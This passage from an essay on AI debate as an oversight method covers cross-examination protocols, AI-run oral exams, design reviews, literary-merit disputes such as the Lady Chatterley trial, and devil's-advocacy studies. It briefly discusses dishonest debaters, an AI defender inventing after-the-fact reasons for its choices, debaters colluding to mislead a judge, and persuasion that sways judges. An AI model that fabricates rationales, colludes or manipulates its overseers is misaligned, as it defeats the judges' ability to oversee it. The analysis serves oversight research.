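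People can't be copied, so the researchers suggested an untested substitute that uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room. If a debater seems to have changed the meaning of a statement, that debater's partner reads the debate only up to that statement and answers the same question the debater was asked. The challenger's partner then sees both answers, and the challenger's team wins if that partner can tell which answer came from the debater's partner.

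### Calculations too large to describe

In theory, cross-examination also lets debate settle more questions. In the halving game for the drone's simulated flight, the defender writes down the software's complete state at the midpoint. If the state is too large for the judge to read, the defender can only describe it roughly, and a huge number of states fit that description. Some may follow from the start of the flight and others may lead to the claimed ending, so the challenger can't say which half contains the error.

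With cross-examination, the challenger can ask saved copies of the defender for any bit of the state at any step. If the copies always agree, the defender has in effect committed to the complete state at every step, and the challenger can look for a step that is wrong. If they disagree, the challenger shows the judge two conflicting answers.

Barnes and colleagues say cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes PSPACE and is probably much larger. NEXP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time, even if the proofs are exponentially long. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the honest one can predict how the other's copies will answer. Cross-examination doesn't remove the limit that Barnes and Christiano found for debaters without such power, because questioning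 doesn't help when neither debater knows where an argument goes wrong.

### Debating a study of caffeine

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use cross-examination in doubly-efficient debate, where the honest side needs only a realistic amount of computing. They let the debaters and the judge question copies of either debater that don't communicate with each other, and the judge can read selected parts of the transcript. Deleting the earlier messages from a language model's input has the same effect as making a copy.

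If people always gave the same answer to a question, one debater could write out the whole calculation and the other could point to a wrong step. Because people disagree, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a protocol that works with probabilities.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to find the relevant studies, discard those with clear flaws and combine the rest. When the first debater discards a study, it must estimate the probability, say 75 percent, that a person would agree the study has a clear flaw. A random number then determines whether the calculation continues with the study treated as flawed. Each debater gets a number from an isolated copy of the other, and the rules combine the two numbers, so the result is random as long as one debater is honest. The second debater can accept the estimate or stop the debate. If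 it stops, people judge whether that one study has a clear flaw, and the first debater wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75 percent.

The number of human judgments stays the same however long the calculation is, but it grows with the square of *K*, which measures how much the final answer can shift when people's answers shift slightly. The protocol therefore suits the same error-tolerant conclusions as the later protocols. The constants in the proof are also so large that even when *K* is 1, the disputed step needs about 20 million judgments, so the theorem shows how the required work grows rather than providing a practical procedure. It also assumes that debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues say may overestimate AI systems.

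### Defending a thesis

Universities have long tested large works by questioning their authors. In a thesis defense, examiners who have read the thesis may ask why the author chose a method, how a result in one chapter fits a claim in another, or what would follow if an assumption were false. To answer, the author has to connect parts of the work that a reader might otherwise judge separately.

Some teachers are returning to this kind of questioning now that AI can write the work students hand in. In *You won’t be able to AI your way through an oral exam*, Gecker (2026) describes a biomedical engineering class at Cornell University in which students give an instructor an "oral defense" without using any technology.

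Human examiners are often inconsistent. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) cites evidence that differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25 in the UK's MRCP clinical examinations for doctors. It also cites a study in which 28 people graded introductory programming work with a shared rubric, and their grades were almost completely unreliable. Oral examinations also take a lot of time. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites a course with 628 students in which two five-minute examinations per student took about 180 hours of staff time.

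### Examinations by AI

AI examiners are much cheaper than human ones. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, 2026) built one after noticing that many students with polished project reports couldn't explain a single decision in them. It questions each student aloud about their project and then about a case from the course. Sarne and colleagues had an AI system examine students on their own code, with each question tied to particular lines. Challen and Zilles designed a system in which one AI agent talks to the student while a second, which has the reference answers, decides what to ask and gives the grade.

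| Examination | Students | Format | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipeirotis and Rizakos, fall 2025 | 36 | Spoken, about 22 minutes | $0.29 for grading |
| Ipeirotis and Rizakos, spring 2026 | 37 | Spoken, about 30 minutes | $0.96 for grading |
| Sarne and colleagues, spring 2026 | 247 | Typed, 16 minutes allowed | At most $1.37 |
| Challen and Zilles, spring 2026 | 11 | Typed, about 20 minutes | About $0.25 |

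The first two figures leave out a $99 monthly subscription for the voice service. At the service's ordinary rates, a 30-minute spoken examination would cost about $3.40 in total.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos had three AI models grade each transcript on five criteria. The models gave identical scores 29 percent of the time in the fall and 49 percent in the spring. After they read one another's scores and reasons, agreement rose to 74 and 86 percent. This later agreement is weaker evidence that the grades were right, because the models may have simply moved toward one another's scores. Ipeirotis and Rizakos can't rule this out, though they report that the models cited specific passages when they changed a score.

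In an informal check, the instructor's own grades for the fall students were close to those of the most lenient model, but after reading the quotes the stricter models had cited, the instructor accepted most of their scores. More than 1,000 students have now taken an exam on NYU Stern's *Viva*, the public version of the system. *Viva* holds a grade for human review if the models still differ by more than two points on one criterion or three points on the total.

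Some of the questions about code went beyond the line on the screen, such as how files interact or what the program would do with a different input. One student had to explain how a program printed its results in the right order whatever order the signals arrived in. The answer depended on when the program blocked signals, checked for them and printed, so a student who had only memorized what each function does would have struggled.

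### Making the reviewer answer

A reviewer's approval means little if they only skimmed the work. *Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985) describes the usual software design review of its time. Reviewers received a mass of documents three or four weeks in advance and read what they could. They attended a large meeting, where anyone who hadn't understood the design could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing.

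Parnas and Weiss had the designers question the reviewers instead. They tried this on flight software for the Navy's A-7E aircraft. Each reviewer received a questionnaire suited to their expertise and had to answer it from the design documents. One question was "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" If the designers had asked whether such assumptions existed, a reviewer could have said yes without reading anything. After reading the answers, the designers met the reviewers individually or in small groups and could ask them to defend their answers.

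These questions can expose global flaws because they concern what one part of a design assumes about another. Parnas and Weiss define the interface between two modules as the assumptions that the programmers of one make about how the other behaves. They had designers list these assumptions separately from the description of what each module does, so that reviewers could compare the two. In their example of an inconsistency, two statements in a design make different assumptions about which direction an angle is measured in, much like the drone's metres and feet. But each reviewer saw only part of the design, and nobody could answer a question the designers hadn't thought to ask. Parnas and Weiss therefore also asked a few people to review the whole design.

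They report finding "many more errors" than a conventional review would have found, but they give no counts and had no comparison group. Other evidence supports their complaint about careless reviews more than their remedy. In *Systematic Improvement of Technical Reviews in Large-Scale Systems Development*, Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues cite an analysis that attributed 66 percent of the defects it examined to reviews that were skipped, incomplete or badly prepared. *Active design reviews*, a set of University of Washington teaching notes, gives a rule of thumb that reviews from assigned perspectives catch 35 percent more defects than undirected ones. Those reviews resemble the specialist questionnaires but are not the same method.

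If a challenger in a debate reports no flaws, the judge could use such questions to test how well the challenger knows the codebase. Asking in detail how the modules depend on one another would give some evidence, as long as someone can check the answers.

### Asking what would have to change

Software architects also review designs by asking about scenarios. In the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, the people who will own, run and use a system propose events it might face, such as traffic doubling, and choose the most important. The architects then explain how the design would respond to each. A scenario tests the system as a whole because the architects have to trace its effects through every component involved.

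The challenger could reveal the 40 unit conversions scattered through the drone's code by asking what the programmers would have to edit if the company started recording altitude in a different unit. An honest defender would list all 40 places, but a dishonest one might list only 12, which the challenger could refute by pointing to a thirteenth. In the clinic plan, the challenger could ask which later steps would be delayed if the crane arrived three weeks late.

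A scenario review will miss a weakness if nobody proposes the scenario that exposes it. Parnas and Weiss give the example of a design that assumes exactly two sources of altitude information. Reviewers may see no problem with it until someone asks about adding a third.

### Good answers about bad work

The results of Sarne and colleagues suggest that an author can defend a work well even if it is not sound. A separate AI agent graded the quality of each student's code without seeing the examination. On the exercise assigned to all the students, the correlation between examination and code quality scores was −0.07 (95 percent confidence interval −0.21 to 0.06), so students who explained their code well had not, on average, submitted better code. The examination score did correlate with their grade average across the whole degree, at 0.42.

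Sarne and colleagues had hoped for this pattern, because they wanted to measure understanding separately from the code. It does not establish how well a defense predicts code quality. Most of the code was fairly good, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The agent that graded the code also wrongly deducted points from 148 of the 216 students for a fault in a file the staff had supplied. And the researchers did not compare the examination scores with scores given by human examiners.

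Still, an author can understand an artifact well even when it is flawed. The programmer of the drone's second module may understand every line of it and explain correctly why it works in feet. Suppose authors pass an oral defense 90 percent of the time when their artifact is sound and 80 percent of the time when it is flawed. If the artifact was equally likely to be sound or flawed before the defense, a pass lowers the chance of a flaw only from 50 to 47 percent.

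An author can also defend sound work badly. One student told Ipeirotis and Rizakos that the difficulty was sometimes "in articulating my thoughts under pressure in English", not in knowing the material. In the examinations on code, all five students who appealed their oral grades succeeded. One successful appeal in the course involved an answer that became garbled when the student switched between Hebrew and English.

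A good explanation does not show that the author did the work. Sarne and colleagues allowed students to use AI, and one student whose code had strong signs of being machine-written explained it in detail and scored 92. That is fine if the aim is to test the student's understanding. But a judge questioning an AI defender may want to know why it made a choice, and the defender can read the finished code and invent a plausible reason. Comparing answers from saved copies of the model may not expose this, because the copies could all invent the same reason even if it had played no part in the work.

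Challen and Zilles tested their system on simulated students, including a "confident fabricator" who knew nothing about the subject and made up answers. To make sure the AI model playing the student knew nothing, they examined it on an ecological method they had invented. The system gave the fabricator the lowest grade, but the grading agent had been given the right answers. A judge who hasn't read the artifact doesn't have them, so a made-up explanation could easily convince that judge.

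An opponent who has read the artifact can supply knowledge the judge lacks, provided the questions are about the artifact and not the author's motives. Nobody can check whether a defender invented a reason for choosing a building site. But if the defender says that step 212 of the plan is to obtain the license to treat patients, the opponent can read that step and check.

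## Debating literary merit and strategic soundness

Reading one step of a plan can show whether it obtains a license, but no similar check can settle whether a novel is moving or a strategy is wise. People who agree about what every sentence in a book says can still disagree about how good the book is, and they may not agree on any test that would resolve the dispute.

Suppose the widow in the novel still lays a second place at the table after her husband's funeral, in chapters 4, 15 and 28, and no character mentions it. In chapter 39, she puts the second plate back in the cupboard. The defender calls this the most moving moment in the book, while the challenger says the book is cold and the widow never seems like a real person. The defender can quote all four passages in under 100 words. The judge will then know what happened, but probably won't be moved.

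### What an excerpt leaves out

A debater can show a contradiction by quoting two dates, but no quotation can reproduce the effect of the plate, which depends on the hours a reader has spent reading about the widow.

Allen (1960), in *View from the witness box*, objected to judging the merit of sentences "wrenched out of context". His examples were two lines from *King Lear*, "Never, never, never, never, never!" and a request to undo a button. Someone who read only these lines would see a repeated word and a man who needs help with his clothes, but an audience that has watched the whole play knows he is a father holding his dead daughter.

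Philosophers have made the argument more general. Immanuel Kant wrote in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790) that if a poem doesn't please him, neither critics' rules nor other people's praise can prove to him that it is beautiful. Richard Wollheim coined the term "acquaintance principle" for the idea that judgments of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the work and can be passed from one person to another only within narrow limits. If this is right, a judge who hasn't read the novel has only reports of other people's experience to go on.

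Frank Sibley argued in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) that rules can't replace this experience. Pale colors and thin lines may make one drawing delicate and another insipid, so no list of such features guarantees delicacy. This is a problem for the debate protocols that tolerate some errors, because they need an agreed rule for combining subclaims. Nobody has a rule for using facts about a novel's plates, chapters and sentences to work out whether the novel is moving.

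The argument is weaker if the judge needs only a correct verdict. People often choose novels from reviews and are glad they did. A publisher deciding whether to print a book doesn't have to be moved by it, and may only want to predict whether most readers would be. The publisher can test that prediction by giving the book to 20 readers, but for a 100,000-word novel this takes about 133 hours of reading in total. The test also measures popularity, so a defender can reply that many great books bored their first readers.

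### How critics change people's minds

Critics do persuade people, even without rules. Arnold Isenberg argued in *Critical Communication* (1949) that critics give reasons to direct attention to something in the work, and succeed if the other person comes to perceive it as they do. Suppose a reader finishes the novel and finds it cold. A critic mentions the plates, which the reader had barely noticed. The reader turns back to chapter 39 and now finds the widow's silence painful. The critic hasn't proved anything, but the change isn't arbitrary, because the plates are in the book.

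This reader already knew the rest of the novel. How much a critic could show a judge who doesn't know it depends on the quality in dispute. One page can show that a conversation is wooden. If the critic says that most of the dialogue is wooden, the judge can check by reading random pages. To assess a claim that the ending feels unearned, the judge would have to read much longer passages, perhaps the last three chapters and several earlier scenes. Reading forty pages of a 400-page novel takes less than an hour. That is far longer than the judges in the QuALITY debates spent on quotes, but much less time than reading the whole book.

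Sometimes a difference in taste also has a cause that anyone can check. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who sample a cask of wine. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather strap. The key showed that the men had tasted something real, but not how much a trace of leather should count against a wine. Similarly, a challenger who thinks the widow's grief is false might discover that the narrator calls her heartbroken 30 times but almost never shows her grieving. The judge can check this, but must still decide how much it should count against the novel.

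### *Lady Chatterley's Lover* in court

In October 1960, Penguin Books went on trial in London for publishing D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, a book was obscene if its effect, "taken as a whole", tended to deprave and corrupt its likely readers. The publisher could avoid conviction by proving that publication was for the public good, for instance because of the book's literary merit. Both sides could call experts to testify about that merit.

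According to The Conversation's *The Chatterley trial 60 years on*, the jurors received copies of the novel in court, and at the end of the first day the judge told them to read it but not to take it home. The trial resumed several days later. Levin (1960), in *The Lady's Not for Burning*, adds that the prosecutor, Mervyn Griffith-Jones, tried to read passages aloud before the jurors had read the book, but the judge stopped him. The first excerpts people hear can affect how they read everything that follows. A debate judge who will never read the whole novel can't have the same protection, but the nearest substitute is to read the opening chapter and some random pages before the debaters choose any passages.

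Griffith-Jones had also counted the novel's four-letter words, and told the jury that one occurred at least 30 times. Anyone could check the count, but it didn't show what effect the words had. Richard Hoggart, a lecturer in English, testified that they shocked him at first but that the shock wore off as he read on. If he was right, a reader who reaches a passage in chapter 14 reacts to it differently from someone who hears only that passage. Something similar may have happened in the courtroom. *Lady Chatterley triumphant* (Maughan, 2012) reprints a report by C. H. Rolph that describes the words sounding less dirty as the lawyers and witnesses repeated them.

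Griffith-Jones spent much of the trial reading passages aloud and challenging witnesses to defend them. Levin saw "only rapt faces" during these readings, and thought the passages showed Lawrence's integrity better than any witness did. A correspondent for *Partisan Review*, in *London Letter* (1961), also thought the tactic had failed, because it was the prosecutor who sounded coarse. Both writers were on the book's side, so their impressions are weak evidence of what the jurors felt. But if Levin was right, a page can convey some of a novel's merit even when an opponent has chosen it to discredit the book. The jurors had also read the rest of the book by then, which gave them more to weigh against the prosecutor's tone of voice than a judge who hadn't read it would have had.

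Graham Hough, the first defense witness, said that nobody in his senses would write 330 pages for the sake of 30 pages about sex. Griffith-Jones maintained that the other 300 were padding. A debate judge could test that claim by reading random pages from the 300, though one who hasn't read the preceding chapters may mistake a quiet but necessary scene for padding.

### Thirty-five witnesses on one side

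The defense called 35 witnesses, including the novelists E. M. Forster and Rebecca West. The prosecution called no expert to say that the book lacked merit, and didn't question Forster or West. But critics were divided. Buckingham, in *The end of obscenity?*, notes that F. R. Leavis, the leading British critic of the time and an admirer of Lawrence, had dismissed the book as "a bad novel". The prosecution had approached several authors with a low opinion of Lawrence, but none testified.

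The jury therefore heard something close to a consultancy on literary merit. Jurors who had read the book could compare the experts' praise with their own reactions, but a judge who hadn't read it could easily have mistaken the experts' agreement for a consensus among critics. An assigned opponent would make that mistake less likely. But if the opponent would argue against any book, the judge would learn little about how many critics dislike this one.

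Buckingham also finds that the experts did surprisingly little close reading. Much of their testimony was the circular argument that Lawrence was a great writer, so this was a great book. Such testimony depends on the jury's trust in the witness and doesn't help anyone see the novel differently. Hoggart, by contrast, had said that the book treats sex with reverence. When Griffith-Jones read him an explicit passage and asked whether that was reverence, he said it was. The jurors could then consider the passage with his description in mind and decide whether it fitted. Levin thought Hoggart was probably the most effective witness. A debate judge could likewise disregard any praise or blame that a debater doesn't tie to a passage.

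Allen, who testified for the defense, compared the witnesses under cross-examination to someone discussing a painting with a color-blind man. He thought the vocabulary of the prosecutor, Griffith-Jones, was too poor for the subject. Griffith-Jones complained that experts wouldn't answer simple questions with yes or no. Such questions work well for the price of a crane or the unit of an altitude, but forcing a yes or no about literary merit can remove the qualification that makes an answer true. Several witnesses, for example, conceded that the novel contained bad writing but said it was valuable anyway.

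The rules also restricted comparison, one of a critic's best tools. According to Rolph's report, a witness could say that a great gulf separated this novel from similar books, but could not use a particular book to prove it. A debate judge has good reason to allow such comparisons, especially with books the judge has already read. If a debater says the dialogue is as stiff as in a novel the judge disliked, the judge can draw on the experience of reading that novel.

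In his closing speech, Griffith-Jones read a passage that he had not asked any witness about. It appeared to describe anal sex, then a crime in England. The jurors could turn to the page and read the surrounding text, but a judge without the book would have had only the prosecutor's reading. Debaters should therefore not be allowed to introduce new excerpts in a final speech that nobody can answer.

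The judge told the jurors not to pick out passages and call them obscene, as the N.Z. Press Association reported in *Judge Summing Up In "Lady Chatterley" Case* (1960). He also said that the book's merits had to be high enough to outweigh any obscenity. After three hours, the jury unanimously found Penguin not guilty. It gave no reasons, so the jurors may have been convinced of the novel's merit or may have thought it wasn't obscene. No second jury heard only the excerpts, the comparison that would matter most for debate.

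### Devil's advocates in business planning

A strategy's soundness is also hard to judge from excerpts, but for a different reason. A strategy depends on assumptions about the future. Suppose the clinic's planners must choose between one large clinic and three small ones. The large clinic is better if patients will travel 40 kilometres for treatment, but nobody knows whether they will.

Since the late 1960s, researchers have compared several ways of making such decisions:

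- In *consensus*, the group discusses the question until its members agree.
- In *devil's advocacy*, some members propose a plan and others attack it without offering one of their own.
- In *dialectical inquiry*, the opponents start from contrary assumptions and build a rival plan. For the clinic, they would assume that patients won't travel and plan three small sites. The two sides then debate the assumptions before settling on a plan.

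*Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes a further comparison, the *expert approach*, in which the decision rests on analyses and proposals from staff experts. This is close to consultancy. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't.

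In one of the best-known experiments, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) had groups analyze a business case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus, and judges rated the groups' assumptions and plans. The first two methods, which rely on conflict, led to better decisions than consensus but left group members less satisfied. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found much the same with middle managers. The conflict groups made better decisions than the consensus groups and rethought their assumptions more, but accepted the group's decision less readily. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy did equally well. With practice, groups made better decisions in less time.

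One possible explanation is that conflict helps groups make better use of what their members know. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with the average of its members' individual work. The conflict groups did significantly better than their members' average, but the consensus groups did not.

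These results are encouraging for debate, but the people who argued had all studied the case and made the decision themselves. In a debate, an outside judge has to decide who is right after hearing a few selected facts. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experiments measured success by how good the plans looked to raters. A group that has answered many objections may write a more convincing plan without having chosen a better strategy.

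Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, tried to avoid relying on raters. They had 16 four-person groups of students and eight of managers run companies in a computer game. Groups that used dialectical inquiry invested more in factories and research than the others. Chanin and Simko assumed that this showed better long-term planning, but a company can invest too much. Profits over a long game would have been a better measure. The experiment was also small, with only two groups of managers for each method. Its participants preferred the conflict methods to consensus, the opposite of the 1986 result.

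Fifty years of research haven't settled whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy is better. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies. Case and field studies inside organizations support dialectical inquiry, while laboratory experiments favor devil's advocacy. The laboratory groups were mostly students and lacked the leadership that managers provide in an organization. De Dreu and Weingart report that the benefit of disagreement disappears quickly as conflict intensifies, although this may matter less when the debaters are AI systems and an outsider makes the decision.

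Dialectical inquiry has a clear advantage over devil's advocacy when the judge can't study the whole plan. A devil's advocate can raise doubts about any strategy, because every strategy is uncertain. In dialectical inquiry, the challenger has to propose an alternative, such as three small clinics, and say what would make it the better choice. The dispute then narrows to how far patients will travel, and the debaters can look for records from similar districts. If the planners also disagree about whether to treat the most patients or reach the remotest villages, records can't settle that disagreement, and someone with the authority to choose has to decide which goal matters more.

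### When debaters must learn what the judge values

The same problem affects training, because an AI debater that argues about literary merit has to discover what its judge counts as merit, usually from the verdicts alone. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) analyze this mathematically in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In their model, the debaters know which standards the judge might have, but not which one the judge uses. In each round, one debater proposes a yes-or-no answer to a new question, the two exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The correct answer is the one that a debater could defend before this judge against every possible reply, but the debaters never find out what it is.

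Debaters who oppose each other can learn badly in this setting. In one example, the answer to some questions is always no, but the judge accepts it only if the first debater happens to choose the right one of two arguments, so an opponent can make the first debater lose about half of these rounds. The judge's first verdict would reveal the answer to another question. A debater that minimizes only its worst-case losses has no reason to learn that answer, because it cannot guarantee losing less than half the time anyway, and it may keep giving wrong answers half the time. Two debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's standard make at most one mistake.

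The example is artificial, and a debater that also tried to do well in ordinary cases would avoid the trap. Cooperation is also risky because debaters who share a goal other than the truth could work together to mislead the judge. Still, the result suggests that letting AI systems explore a judge's standard together before they compete might help.

Mistaken verdicts can do more damage here than in standard online learning, where the learner sees an answer after every round. Suppose the debaters could learn a standard with at most *d* mistakes if the judge always applied it correctly. Lechner and colleagues show that, for some sets of standards, *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. In standard online learning, the extra mistakes grow roughly in proportion to *k* alone. A tired or inconsistent judge of novels could therefore mislead the debaters badly. Human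 judges can reduce the problem by explaining their verdicts, which the model doesn't allow for.

The model also assumes that the judge's standard stays the same, but good criticism often changes it. A judge who learns to notice the widow's plates may value restraint in the next novel too. A debater might also change the judge's taste through persuasive skill alone, which is a danger now that AI can shift people's political opinions more than elite human debaters can. The judge ends up agreeing in both cases, and the transcript may not show whether this came from insight or pressure.

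After debates about many novels, the judge could partly check the verdicts by reading 20 randomly chosen novels from the set in full. If a full reading would reverse 15 percent of the verdicts, the judge has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one reversal among the 20. Some judges will be reluctant to admit that they were wrong, so it would be better for someone who has not seen the debates to read the same books. But when that reader disagrees with the judge, the debate may have misled the judge, or the two may have different tastes.
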